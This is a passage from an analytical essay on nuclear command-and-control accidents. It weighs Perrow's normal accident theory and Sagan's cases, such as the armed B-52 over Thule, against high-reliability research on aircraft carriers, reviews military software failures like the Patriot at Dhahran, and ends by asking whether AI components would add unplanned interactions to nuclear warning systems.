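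According to Sagan, NORAD learned that the warning was false only after Tampa failed to explode. Infrared warning satellites were not yet in service, so officers could not check the radar report against another type of sensor. The error did no harm because nobody launched anything on the basis of a single radar. Under a launch-on-warning policy, NORAD would have learned of the error too late to prevent a launch.

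Some of these incidents fit Perrow's theory better than others. Moorestown is the closest match, since a tape, a satellite and an improvised radar network together misled people who had only minutes to respond. During the U-2 flight, separate routines also interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. The Vandenberg launch, though, was not tightly coupled, because officers had several days in which they could have called off the test. Perrow's two variables are hardly needed to explain Malmstrom, where the officers knew what the safety rule was for and went around it.

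### The bomber over Thule

Sagan's most telling example of redundancy is a bomber that the Strategic Air Command used as a backup for a radar. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union developed missiles that could reach the United States, and the Air Force responded with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of large radars that included one at Thule in Greenland. The Strategic Air Command planned to launch its vulnerable bombers when the radars warned of an attack, so if the link to Thule went dead, it had to know whether a line had broken or a Soviet bomb had hit the radar.

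NORAD placed sensors called "bomb alarms" at the Thule base to report a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command wanted to be certain and to have a source of warning under its own control, so it kept a B-52 circling overhead. The plane's crew could report whether the base was still there. The aircraft belonged to the airborne alert force, so it carried thermonuclear bombs.

This arrangement works well against a broken line and fails if the bomber crashes and one of its own bombs goes off.

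| Event | Radar link | Bomb alarm | B-52 crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken communications | Dead | No explosion | Reports the base intact |
| Soviet attack on Thule | Dead | Explosion | Silent |
| Accidental explosion of the B-52's bomb near the base | Dead | Explosion | Silent |

The last two rows are identical. A single accident would have made all three sources indicate a Soviet attack, even though they were meant to check one another. Sagan found that nobody in the Pentagon or at the Strategic Air Command's headquarters had imagined this common-mode failure.

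On January 21, 1968, the monitoring bomber caught fire. MiGFlug's *Thule 1968* traces the fire to cloth-covered cushions the crew had stowed on a hot-air outlet under a seat, while the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing B-52G-100-BW Stratofortress 58-0188* attributes it to a faulty heater. The fire cut the electrical power, and the crew bailed out over the base. Six of the seven survived. The bomber flew on and hit the sea ice about seven and a half miles away. The conventional explosives in all four bombs went off and scattered radioactive material over a wide area, but there was no nuclear explosion.

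Several channels might also have been lost at once without a nuclear explosion. Wentworth reports that a friend who worked at Thule and saw the crash said the bomber narrowly missed the building where the submarine cable came ashore, and that the wiring for the bomb alarm ran through the same building. This secondhand memory is weak evidence. If it is right, an ordinary crash a short distance away could have silenced the bomber and cut the bomb alarm together.

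The 1968 crash at Thule did not produce a false warning. It showed that the first part of the sequence was possible, but the bomb designers' precautions held, so the explosion and the mistaken reading in Washington remained hypothetical. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that the United States ended its airborne alert the day after the crash. But Sagan found that the Strategic Air Command kept planning to fly armed B-52s over the Thule radar in future crises.

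The monitor had also been useful at least once. On the night of November 24, 1961, every communication link between the Strategic Air Command and NORAD failed, which cut the command off from all three early-warning sites. According to a list of incidents published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the cause was a single relay station that carried all the supposedly redundant lines. A B-52 near Thule, which was also a redundant safeguard, confirmed that there had been no attack.

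A backup therefore helps when it fails for different reasons from the thing it backs up, and when its own failure does not look like the emergency it is meant to detect. The lines in 1961 could all fail for the same reason, and a crash of the armed bomber could have looked like a nuclear attack. An unarmed aircraft could have reported on the base just as well, and its crash could not have been mistaken for an attack. Nobody has the figures to judge whether the armed bomber made a mistaken response more likely overall, which would require comparing the false alarms it prevented with the small chance that it would cause a catastrophic one.

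Sagan gives several reasons why organizations add backups even where they do little good. Managers need to be seen to act after an accident. A backup can also bring a department more staff, money and independence. The Thule flights, for example, gave the Strategic Air Command its own source of warning. And extra checks can make everybody less careful. In The American Scholar, Sagan calls this the "problem of redundancy problem" and cites an August 2007 incident in which a B-52 flew nuclear cruise missiles across the United States by mistake.

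### Conflicting interests inside the organization

Sagan accepted Perrow's argument about the structure of technical systems and added internal politics to it. Some people at the top of an organization may care most about safety, but others want more output, a larger unit or a promotion, and will take risks to get it. Perrow had already written about such conflicts in organizations generally, and Sagan used them to help explain nuclear accidents.

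The addition explains why anyone builds such a dangerous system and why the organization does not fix the problem after a scare, two questions that structure alone leaves open. At Thule, for example, the rivalry between two commands helps explain why an armed bomber was circling a radar station that already had bomb alarms. Sagan told a scientific meeting in 1995 that the "parochial interests" of members limit what they learn from accidents and near-accidents. Malmstrom is his plainest example, because the people who knew most about the rigged missiles had good reason to hide the rigging.

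He also found that the commands had not changed the procedures behind the Vandenberg, Malmstrom and Moorestown incidents, and had repeated many of the same risky operations during the October 1973 alert. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit the same pattern, and one of them again involved a training tape.

Adding politics to Perrow's theory makes it more realistic but harder to refute, because conflicting interests are compatible with both an accident and the absence of one. Andrew Hopkins's complaint that such additions replace the theory instead of extending it has some force, since a reader could accept everything Sagan says about Malmstrom and still reject the idea that complexity and coupling make accidents inevitable. The Thule case is better evidence for the combined theory because explaining it requires both parts. Competition between commands put the bomber there, and an interaction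 nobody had noticed made it dangerous.

### Did the safeguards work, or was it luck?

In their own reviews of the Cuban crisis, the Defense Department credited the armed forces with "an exemplary degree of professional competence and skill", and the Air Force called its response outstanding. On this view, close calls are to be expected in such a large operation, and the system should be judged a success because it caught them.

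Some of the record supports this. In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the crew of a B-52 carrying at least three thermonuclear weapons made a navigation error over Alaska and flew about 1,300 miles toward the Soviet Union without noticing. According to Toton and Scouras, following Sagan, ground controllers in Alaska spotted the error and ordered the bomber to turn when it was within 300 miles of Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters could probably have reached it by then, but one part of the system had corrected another, as redundancy is meant to ensure. The bombs at Thule are a second case in which the design worked.

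Craig, like Sagan, thinks the near-misses count against high-reliability theory. He argues that war was avoided less because the system worked than because of individuals' common sense, the restraint of people outside the organization, such as the Soviet pilots, and "simple dumb luck". In one incident he describes, on October 25, a guard at a military center in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence. The figure was a bear, but the shot set off an alarm at an air base in Wisconsin that wrongly indicated war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

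Much of the disagreement is about how to classify the man in the car. High-reliability theorists want organizations to train people who can act sensibly when the plan fails, so they can count him and the American pilots over Alaska as evidence for their side. Sagan's side can answer that a safe system would not have needed him. Both descriptions are fair, and the incident alone isn't enough to choose between them. The Soviet pilots' restraint is different because American training didn't produce it. Where an incident ended safely only because the adversary did not notice or react, the organization's reliability had little to do with the outcome.

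Toton and Scouras's more practical objection is that the official praise is reassuring only if one believes people will also catch every future close call in time. They also admit that nobody has estimated how likely any of these incidents was to lead to war. Each would have led to war only if further steps had followed the mistake. At Vandenberg, for example, the Soviets would have had to see the launch, misread it and decide to act, and historians have no evidence that they did any of these.

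The peaceful outcome is weak evidence of how dangerous these incidents were. Suppose there were ten of them, independent of one another. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of starting a war, the chance of at least one war was about 65 percent. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, it was about 1 percent. Peace was less than three times as likely in the second case as in the first, so somebody who began with a firm opinion either way has little reason to change it.

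Sagan's cases also can't show how often the system failed. He had to look for things that had gone wrong, and his cases don't show how many flights, tests and watches passed without trouble. Craig himself mentions some 20 million miles of B-52 alert flights connected with the crisis, without one reported accident. The cases do establish that dangerous interactions happened in an organization with every reason to prevent them, that some of the precautions created new dangers, and that senior leaders did not know about much of it.

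Historians have moved some way toward Sagan's view of the Cuban missile crisis. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, traces a shift from early accounts of brilliant management by Kennedy to a picture of a dangerous draw, reached through miscalculation, last-minute compromise and good luck. Because this judgment covers the whole confrontation, including its leaders' decisions, it supports a theory about accidents only indirectly.

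In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan concludes that the military controlled its nuclear weapons less successfully than people had thought, but more successfully than anyone should reasonably have expected. He did not think the organizations were incompetent. They had been told to keep weapons ready to fire at any moment, even after a devastating attack, and never to have a serious accident with them, and he doubted any organization could fully do both.

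## How did high-reliability theorists answer Sagan?

High-reliability theory, which Sagan contrasted with Perrow's, began with three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley: the political scientist Todd La Porte, the physicist Gene Rochlin and the psychologist Karlene Roberts. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* dates the start of their work to 1984, the year Perrow's *Normal Accidents* came out. They wanted to study organizations that did dangerous work every day and had few accidents. Their main cases were Pacific Gas & Electric's power grid, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers.

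High-reliability theorists observed organizations directly. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe following two aircraft carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea, and talking with sailors of all ranks. By their own account, they had done little yet to compare the carriers with other organizations, so their work is better evidence of what careful organizations do than of whether that care keeps them safe.

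Serious accidents were rare on aircraft carrier decks, even though Perrow's theory would seem to predict them there. Aircraft land and take off close to fuel and live bombs, many of the crew are about twenty, and almost all of them leave within about forty months. Rochlin and his colleagues thought that probably no one in the Navy knew all the tasks involved.

### What the Berkeley group saw

An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations events can move too fast to ask permission up the chain of command. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck therefore has a duty to stop flights if he sees a danger. Officers may criticize his judgment afterwards, but they don't punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him publicly if he was right.

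La Porte and Paula Consolini generalized this in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), which described organizations that switch between patterns of authority. In quiet periods, people follow rank and procedure. When the tempo rises, decisions pass to whoever has the relevant skill, and in an emergency everybody takes up a role they have rehearsed. When an air traffic controller is getting busy, for example, colleagues gather behind him, watch for conflicts he might miss and offer suggestions. Perrow had found no way to combine central control with local discretion. The Berkeley researchers answered that an organization can have each at different times, provided its members have practiced the change.

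The group also saw people constantly checking one another. Landing aircraft catch a cable stretched across the deck, and crews must set the engines behind the cables for each aircraft's weight. Too heavy a setting can tear off the aircraft's hook, and too light a setting can let the aircraft roll off the deck into the sea. Four teams set the four engines by hand in separate compartments, while as many as a dozen people elsewhere listen in. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 landings on the *Enterprise*, requiring about a million separate settings, with no record of an aircraft lost to a setting error. Rochlin and colleagues used the recollections of experienced crew across the fleet to estimate about one uncorrected error with serious consequences per million settings.

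Because the teams work separately, only a mistake from the control tower can mislead all of them, and the tower has further checks. The armed bomber over Thule lacked this independence. The ship has little room for spare departments, so it also relies on officers who have learned one another's jobs and can take over.

The constant turnover helped in one way, because there were always newcomers to teach and so training never stopped. The group described the ship as one gigantic school and believed that the constant teaching kept experienced people from growing complacent. One carrier they followed lost two weeks of its workup, the period of drills before deployment, because the Navy wanted to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the risks were visibly higher.

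Written procedures on a carrier are largely a record of past errors to avoid. La Porte and Consolini added that reliable organizations reward people for reporting mistakes, including their own, because trial and error is a poor way to learn when the next error could be a disaster. The Navy was also cautious about new equipment. Operators of advanced radars still logged data with grease pencils, and crews generally adopted a new method only after a unit had shown in the field that it was better. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed findings like these into five principles.

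The Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia. Good organization probably explains some of the drop, but these two numbers don't show how much. Carriers also gained angled decks, better landing lights and approach radar after the Second World War, and the totals don't account for how much the Navy flew each year.

### The exchange of 1994

In December 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* printed a debate about Sagan's book. In *A Strawman Speaks Up*, La Porte complained that his group had never claimed that hazardous organizations could run without accidents. The group had asked how some organizations did so well at work that existing theory predicted would go badly, and had described what it found. Sharing the habits of reliable organizations does not guarantee that an organization will be safe. La Porte thought Sagan had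 turned the descriptions into a rival theory that was easy to knock down.

The group's earlier writing gives him considerable support. The 1987 article first grants that the idea of normal accidents seems well grounded in both experience and theory. But it also says that in the organizations under study "devotion to a zero rate of error is almost matched by performance", and that the Navy's record strongly challenges existing theory. A reader could reasonably conclude that good organization can overcome most of the hazard. Sagan's book mostly attributed this weaker belief to the school, but its table summarizing the two theories said that good design and management can prevent accidents, and La Porte's objection to the table was fair.

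Perrow subtitled his comment *The Enhancement of a Theory of Accidents*. He welcomed what Sagan had added about group interests and power, an addition that Andrew Hopkins later said replaced the theory, but he remained unconvinced by the Berkeley findings. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a rejoinder to a later commentary by Perrow, reports that he still considered normal accidents inevitable whether or not an organization follows high-reliability practices.

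La Porte and Rochlin answered Perrow in the same issue. They saw their research as complementary to his, because he asks why such systems fail and they ask how some of them go so long without failing. Their position is sensible, and nothing in the carrier studies contradicts the claim that a system accident will happen eventually. But it doesn't establish how much good organization lowers the rate of such accidents, which is what governments most need to know.

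In his reply, *Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability*, Sagan focused less on whether anyone had promised perfection than on why an organization would behave as the Berkeley group described. If safety depends on honest reports and on leaders who put it first, a theory of reliability has to explain when people have reasons to report honestly and leaders have reasons to prioritize safety.

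The carrier research group rarely saw anyone hoard information or undermine a colleague. Officers of the same rank compete for ratings, but each of them does better if the whole unit performs well. The group thought politics was a minor factor below captain and mattered more at higher ranks. It also called the Navy a "can-do" organization that hates to admit it isn't ready. Both remarks fit Sagan's account of Malmstrom, where the pressure to get missiles ready came from the top of the command. The practices seen on the flight deck may therefore be hard to reproduce among the commanders who make nuclear policy.

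The exchange settled little. Rijpma (1997) tried to connect the two schools in *Complexity, Tight–Coupling and Reliability*. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) thought the schools had talked past each other, and Leveson later proposed an alternative to both. More than 25 years after the exchange, Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, found the core arguments remarkably stable, with critics still complaining that the central concepts lack precise definitions.

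### What would count against either theory?

In 1990 Roberts proposed counting how many times an organization could have failed with catastrophic results but did not. If the answer is in the tens of thousands, the organization is highly reliable. This test doesn't count actual failures, so an airline that crashed on 50 of its 50,000 flights would pass. And if a safe record is what makes an organization "highly reliable", the same record can't also be evidence that its practices keep it safe.

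One example of the difficulty is the *Enterprise*, which ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, while the group was studying carriers. A defender of high-reliability theory could say that the ship had stopped being a high-reliability organization, or that the group had studied flight operations and the accident was one of navigation. The second reply is fair, because *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the field, says that the original research covered subunits that may not represent the whole organization. Rochlin and colleagues suggested that the accident was partly due to a difficult exercise that combined parts of two normally separate ones. This response is the most useful because it makes a testable prediction that crews will have more accidents when the Navy compresses their training.

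The 1987 article contained one prediction, about the Soviet navy, which was fitting out a large carrier and had no experience of running one. The group expected the navy to need several workups of two or three years each before it came near Western performance, and to lose lives along the way unless it was remarkably lucky. This is a weak test of the group's theory, because almost any theory would predict accidents among beginners.

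The case against high-reliability theory would be stronger if researchers recorded organizations' practices in advance and found that those with good reporting, training and cross-checks later had as many serious accidents as similar organizations without them. Researchers could test Perrow's theory by asking people who don't know the accident records to rate systems for complexity and coupling. If the systems rated high on both had no more system accidents than the others, with comparable management and exposure, the theory would be wrong about what causes those accidents. A long run of safe years in one system can't show this, because Perrow didn't predict how often accidents would happen. Further accidents elsewhere are also weak support for his theory. *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?* observes that accidents have continued since his book,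 while critics have found his emphasis on technology too narrow.

The Berkeley cases are also an imperfect test of Perrow's theory. He had already credited air traffic control with reducing both complexity and coupling, so he would expect it to succeed. Rochlin and colleagues note that controllers keep aircraft five miles apart, which provides slack. Aircraft carriers are a better test because they operate much closer to their limits, although a single bad landing is unlikely to destroy the ship.

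A safe record is also stronger evidence when it includes more chances to fail. If each of *n* independent trials has a 3/*n* chance of failure, the chance of no failures is about 5 percent. A clean record therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above 3/*n*. For the million settings on the *Enterprise*, that is an impressive limit of about 3 in a million.

A warning center has far fewer trials. Suppose it judges 100 serious alarms a year, roughly what Perrow's account implies, and goes ten years without a disastrous mistake. The upper limit on its rate of disastrous mistakes is 3 in 1,000 alarms, so ten clean years are compatible with one such mistake every three or four years.

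Near-misses can support either theory, as Sagan's cases did, but a list of them is more informative if it records which check caught each error. If four independent checks each caught nine errors out of ten, then of 10,000 errors the first would catch 9,000, the second 900, the third 90 and the fourth 9, and one would get through. Figures like these would favor the Berkeley account. If the last check caught hundreds, the earlier checks would be weak or would be missing the same errors, and the evidence would favor Perrow and Sagan even if no accident had happened yet. The list would be of little use unless people reported errors honestly at every stage.

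### Did nuclear warning meet the group's own conditions?

The Berkeley group did not think every organization could achieve high reliability. La Porte titled a 1996 article *High Reliability Organizations: Unlikely, Demanding and At Risk*. The group associated high reliability with well-understood technology, frequent practice with feedback, close outside scrutiny, and enough money for training and spare capacity. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues against deploying AI where the surrounding organization cannot be highly reliable, so whether nuclear warning met these conditions before AI matters to the decision to add it.

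Money was the easiest condition to meet. The United States spent heavily on its nuclear forces in the Cold War and could afford several kinds of sensor and round-the-clock staff. Some of this spending increased readiness and reduced safety, as with the armed bomber at Thule, but aircraft carriers involve the same trade-off. They would be less dangerous with fewer aircraft on deck, but the Navy packs them tightly for striking power.

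Engineers understood the sensors fairly well too, including what could fool each type. They understood the computers and communications between the sensors and the command posts less well, as the faulty chip and the stray training tape showed. Carrier crews also lack a complete picture of their system, but they make up for it with constant practice, handling 600 to 1,000 cable settings on a busy day.

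The condition was half met at best. Warning crews handled false alarms daily, and when no warheads arrived, they learned that they had been right to dismiss the alarms. Missile tests and space launches also let them check that the sensors could detect a real rocket. But they never had to recognize a real nuclear attack, which was the decision that mattered most, so nobody could find out how often they would wrongly dismiss one. Exercises fill part of this gap, though simulated attacks on tape contributed to the false warnings at Moorestown in 1962 and in Colorado in 1979.

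Outside scrutiny was weaker still. The public notices when aircraft collide or the power fails, but most nuclear incidents stayed secret for years. In one exception, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported on the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 within months of the second episode. Even so, no outsider watched the warning centers day to day the way airlines, regulators and the press watch air traffic control.

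A high-reliability theorist can accept nearly everything Sagan found and reply that nuclear command never fully qualified as a high-reliability organization. But a theorist who defends the theory this way concedes Sagan's main point about nuclear weapons, and can't cite the success of aircraft carriers as evidence that nuclear warning is safe.

Even if a government met all four conditions, a warning officer couldn't simply stop whenever he was in doubt, as a sailor can stop flights. A sailor who stops them for no good reason usually only delays the ship's work, but if a warning officer wrongly dismisses a real attack under launch on warning, the country could lose many of its land-based missiles.

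Nuclear command also differs from the organizations the Berkeley group studied because it involves an adversary. Those organizations could train their own people and rewrite their own procedures, but American commanders could not train the Soviet officers who were watching their alerts or rewrite those officers' procedures. Hayes (2015), in *Nuclear command-and-control in the Millennials era*, points out that the Cold War's national command systems together formed a larger system, which could have failed catastrophically even if each country's part had worked.

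## Do past military software accidents fit either theory?

Perrow and the Berkeley group wrote mostly about how people run hazardous systems already in use. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that the decisive choices in military software often come years earlier, when officials write the contract and engineers decide what the program must do.

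His explanation starts with "waterfall" development, in which the contractor works through requirements, design, coding and testing in that order, and users try the software only near the end. Developers therefore don't see how a tired crew reads the display, and may never learn how long or in what conditions the crew will run the equipment. If users find a hazard during testing, a redesign has usually become too expensive, so the military fields the software and leaves operators to cope. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, told Ding that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army still gave the interface to soldiers because it had already paid for it.

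### The missed Scud at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, a Patriot air defense battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, traces the failure to a rounding error. The system's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software converted the count to seconds to predict where a missile would appear next. One tenth has no exact binary form, and the computer could keep only 24 binary digits, so the converted time was slightly short. The error grew by about a millionth of a second for every second the system ran, so the radar searched farther and farther from where the missile would be.

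| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

A Patriot battery could no longer track a Scud after running for about 20 hours, and the one at Dhahran had been running for more than 100. Restarting it would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

The designers had expected Patriot units to operate in Europe, running for a few hours before moving on. In Saudi Arabia the batteries mostly stayed in one place. On February 11 the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing the shift after eight hours. Officials assumed other users didn't run their systems that long, but they corrected the software and released the new version on February 16. On February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. According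 to GAO, the correction reached Dhahran on February 26. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which draws on Army documents, reports that the tape carrying the correction arrived in Saudi Arabia on February 24, a day before the attack, but reached the battery's computer only afterwards. Both dates may be right if the tape took two days to cross the country.

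Ding argues convincingly that the Patriot accident was not "normal", because specialists understood the cause and had a remedy. His claim that a better organizational culture in the Army could not have prevented it is much harder to accept. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders to their Patriots for fear of causing a shutdown, while the Israelis used them and found the fault. Nobody in the project office used the Israeli figures to work out the 20-hour limit on continuous operation. An instruction to restart the system every few hours would have been enough, and high-reliability theorists would expect a good organization to send one.

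### Three accidents and an airlift

On July 3, 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them, as an attacker might. Aegis displays didn't show whether an aircraft was rising or falling, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, had pushed unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. He told Ding that the Navy reviewed a requirements document in one meeting of a few hours. The 153-page official report on the shootdown never mentions RCA.

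Jaffe also granted that some of his managers' objections were valid, including that the screen was crowded and that radar data could have made the indicator unreliable. A second explanation of the mistake fits Perrow's theory better. Aegis may have automatically replaced the airliner's track number with one from another American ship, then given the old number to a Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who asked about the old number would have heard about a descending plane. Ding answers that specialists knew about this risk and that the software should have alerted the crew. That is a fair criticism of the design, but the incident would still be the kind of unplanned interaction that Perrow described.

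The Patriot failed again in 2003, at the start of the Iraq war. One battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. About a week after that, a Patriot killed the pilot of a Navy F/A-18. These three incidents made up a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. Training exercises had already shown that the system was poor at telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Testers had also found that it could mistake an aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars, but nobody fixed the fault or covered it in crew training. Better operators might not have saved the Tornado, since the battery's crew had about one minute to decide and little information except the system's classification.

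Ding traces these faults to how the Army and the contractor Raytheon had developed Patriot software since 1985. That leaves open what crews could manage until the design was fixed. He concedes that the F/A-18 case fits normal accident theory best, because neighboring Patriot radars could generate false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft.

In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. About an hour earlier, the captain had put the navigation system into a backup mode that let several stations on the ship take over the steering. The crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller, and their touch screens lacked the feel of a mechanical throttle. The Navy had modernized the system without consulting its own experts on human factors. Crews it surveyed after the collision overwhelmingly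 preferred mechanical controls.

High-reliability theorists would point out that the *McCain*'s crew was exhausted and badly trained. But the captain had grown used to backup mode partly because he didn't understand some of the automated functions, and that mode removed built-in safeguards. An experienced officer thus made his ship less safe by departing from normal procedure, contrary to what the theory would predict.

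Ding contrasts these accidents with one success. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the Air Force planned flights with a tool from Kessel Run, its in-house software unit, which builds programs in short cycles and has users try each version. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the team repaired it within 12 hours while liaison officers passed on what users needed. The military flew out more than 120,000 people.

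The Kabul evacuation was a single operation, as Ding says, and the likely harm from a software fault was that a plane would have no refueling tanker and would have to land somewhere that wouldn't accept its passengers. Planners also had hours to repair the tool, whereas a Patriot crew has a minute. The three accidents have a different weakness as evidence, which is that Ding doesn't compare them with waterfall projects that stayed safe. Waterfall development was the Pentagon's usual method, so most accidents with Pentagon software would involve waterfall projects even if the method did no harm.

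The Space Shuttle's flight software was developed in much the same order, with NASA specifying the requirements in detail before anyone wrote code. The software had extraordinarily few errors in flight, according to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in her Nautilus Institute essay. She credits this partly to NASA's decision to run the software work itself instead of leaving it to the hardware contractor. The Air Force also ran the software work itself with Kessel Run, so control by the customer may matter more than the order in which developers work.

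### Accidents in which nothing fails

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) objects that Perrow and the Berkeley group both assume accidents begin when something fails. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, so a chemical plant can produce its chemicals reliably and still be unsafe because it poisons its neighbors.

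Her standard example is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft lowered its legs during the descent, the legs produced brief false signals, which engineers had expected. The software treated these signals as a sign of landing and shut down the engines, and the craft crashed. The legs, the software and the engines all worked as specified. In another case, a Navy pilot carrying out a planned test aimed a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead and fired. He did not know that the software could substitute a missile in a better position, and it launched a live one.

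Perrow's definition of a system accident requires several failures, so strictly speaking it excludes these cases, but his explanation, an interaction that nobody planned, fits them very well. Leveson and colleagues disagree with Perrow mainly about how much engineers can do to prevent such accidents. They accept that complexity and coupling raise the risk, but they object to his classifying whole industries by these properties, because engineers choose them for each design. His chart puts nuclear weapons in the most dangerous quarter, though none has detonated by accident, and puts mining, which has a terrible record, fairly low. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have placed some systems according to how often he thought they had accidents. Leveson's group also says engineers can often remove a hazard or simplify a design instead of adding another backup.

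Leveson's own model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person or a program, sends commands to the level below it, receives feedback, and keeps a model of that level's current state. Commanders control operators through orders and training, operators control software, and software controls equipment. Accidents happen when the limits on commands are too weak or when a controller's model doesn't match reality, as when the lander's software registered a landing in mid-descent.

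In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency used a method based on STAMP to look for ways its new system might launch an interceptor by mistake. The Nautilus Institute essay describes some of the findings through a fictional version of that system. In this version, the software readies a launch station if an operator enters a "Weapons Free" command and at least one missile track is "active". Tracks stop being active after a certain time without radar contact, after the predicted moment of impact, or after a confirmed interception. The analysts noticed that an operator could switch off all three rules. Old tracks would then stay active indefinitely, and an accidental "Weapons Free" command could ready the launch station with no missile in the sky, even though every component was working as intended.

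Such a flaw is easy to correct once someone finds it, and the analysts found it before it caused an accident. This is good evidence against the view that people can discover dangerous interactions only in hindsight, though we can't infer from it how many others the analysts missed.

### What Borning and Parnas said about nuclear software

Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, recounts that on October 5, 1960, the American warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. The radar at Thule had detected the rising moon. Nobody had considered the moon when specifying how the system should respond, so this seems to have been another error in which no part broke.

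Borning considered specification the hardest problem in building such software. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification accounts for everything it should, such as the moon. Testing has a similar limit, because designers test for the circumstances they expect. Routine operation soon exposes an oversight like the moon, but nobody can safely stage several high nuclear alerts to find the remaining oversights.

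He thought the limits were even more severe for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned shield against ballistic missiles, because testing the whole system under battle conditions would require a nuclear war. The software engineer David Parnas had joined the dispute over the project by August 1985, when the RISKS Forum (1985), an online digest about computer hazards, listed him as a contributor on the subject. Borning cites Parnas's critique of how program proofs and automatic programming, in which a computer writes the program from the specification, might be used in missile defense.

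The test messages that a faulty chip corrupted in 1980 had carried none of the standard error checks, and Borning expected ordinary good engineering to bring substantial improvement. He still argued that no country should adopt weapons or policies that depend on such computers working without failure.

### How far better procurement could help with AI

If Ding is right, early user feedback and firmer control of procurement could prevent many failures that Perrow would call inevitable. Warning officers could tell developers of a machine-learning component how long it will run without a restart, which displays crews misread and what else appears on the same screen. The government could require recorders and run its own tests. Nuclear warning systems have needed such attention before. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* found poorly defined requirements and flawed testing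 across defense software, and used as its example the Cheyenne Mountain warning center upgrade, which was eight years late.

Ding favors iterative development as the remedy, but Leveson calls it nonsensical to build a safety-critical system before deciding what it must do. She would also keep AI out of NC3 entirely because she thinks nobody can adequately assure its safety. Frequent revision is also dangerous, since Borning quotes an estimate that 20 to 50 percent of software corrections introduce a new error. Ding concedes that continuous delivery without a requirements specification may not suit nuclear command. The sensible compromise is to involve users before finalizing the requirements, then release changes slowly.

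Learned components will make both approaches harder. The analysts found the flaw in the missile defense software by reading its specification and asking developers what "active" meant. A learned classifier has no written criterion to read, although engineers can still restrict what the rest of the system does with its output. User feedback is also limited, because no warning officer has ever seen a real attack.

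None of Ding's cases involved nuclear command or modern machine learning, so they don't test his theory on either. He uses the one nuclear false alarm he discusses, from November 1979, to illustrate normal accident theory rather than his own, because training data entered the live system just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed, a coincidence he thinks nobody could reasonably have predicted.

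## Do learned components create interactions that nobody planned?

Long before anyone thought of adding AI, warning systems went wrong over things their designers had never considered. The clearest example is the false alarm of October 5, 1960, when the new radar station at Thule picked up the rising moon. Ray's official Air Force history, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, reports that the Air Force's requirement of November 1957 called for the radar network to aim for 100 percent reliability and to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. Limited funds had also left Thule without a tracking radar, which was meant to reduce false alarms. It had only scanning radars, each with two fan-shaped beams, one above the other.

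The moon entered the lower radar fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. A missile would have moved between them much faster, since its whole flight would have taken 33 to 46 minutes, but the moon still set off a level-five alarm, the highest at the time. The computer predicted no points of impact, so officers at NORAD treated the alarm as false. According to Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, the Strategic Air Command did the same. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, notes that some accounts describe a sense of panic, but the two government-sponsored histories support the calmer version.

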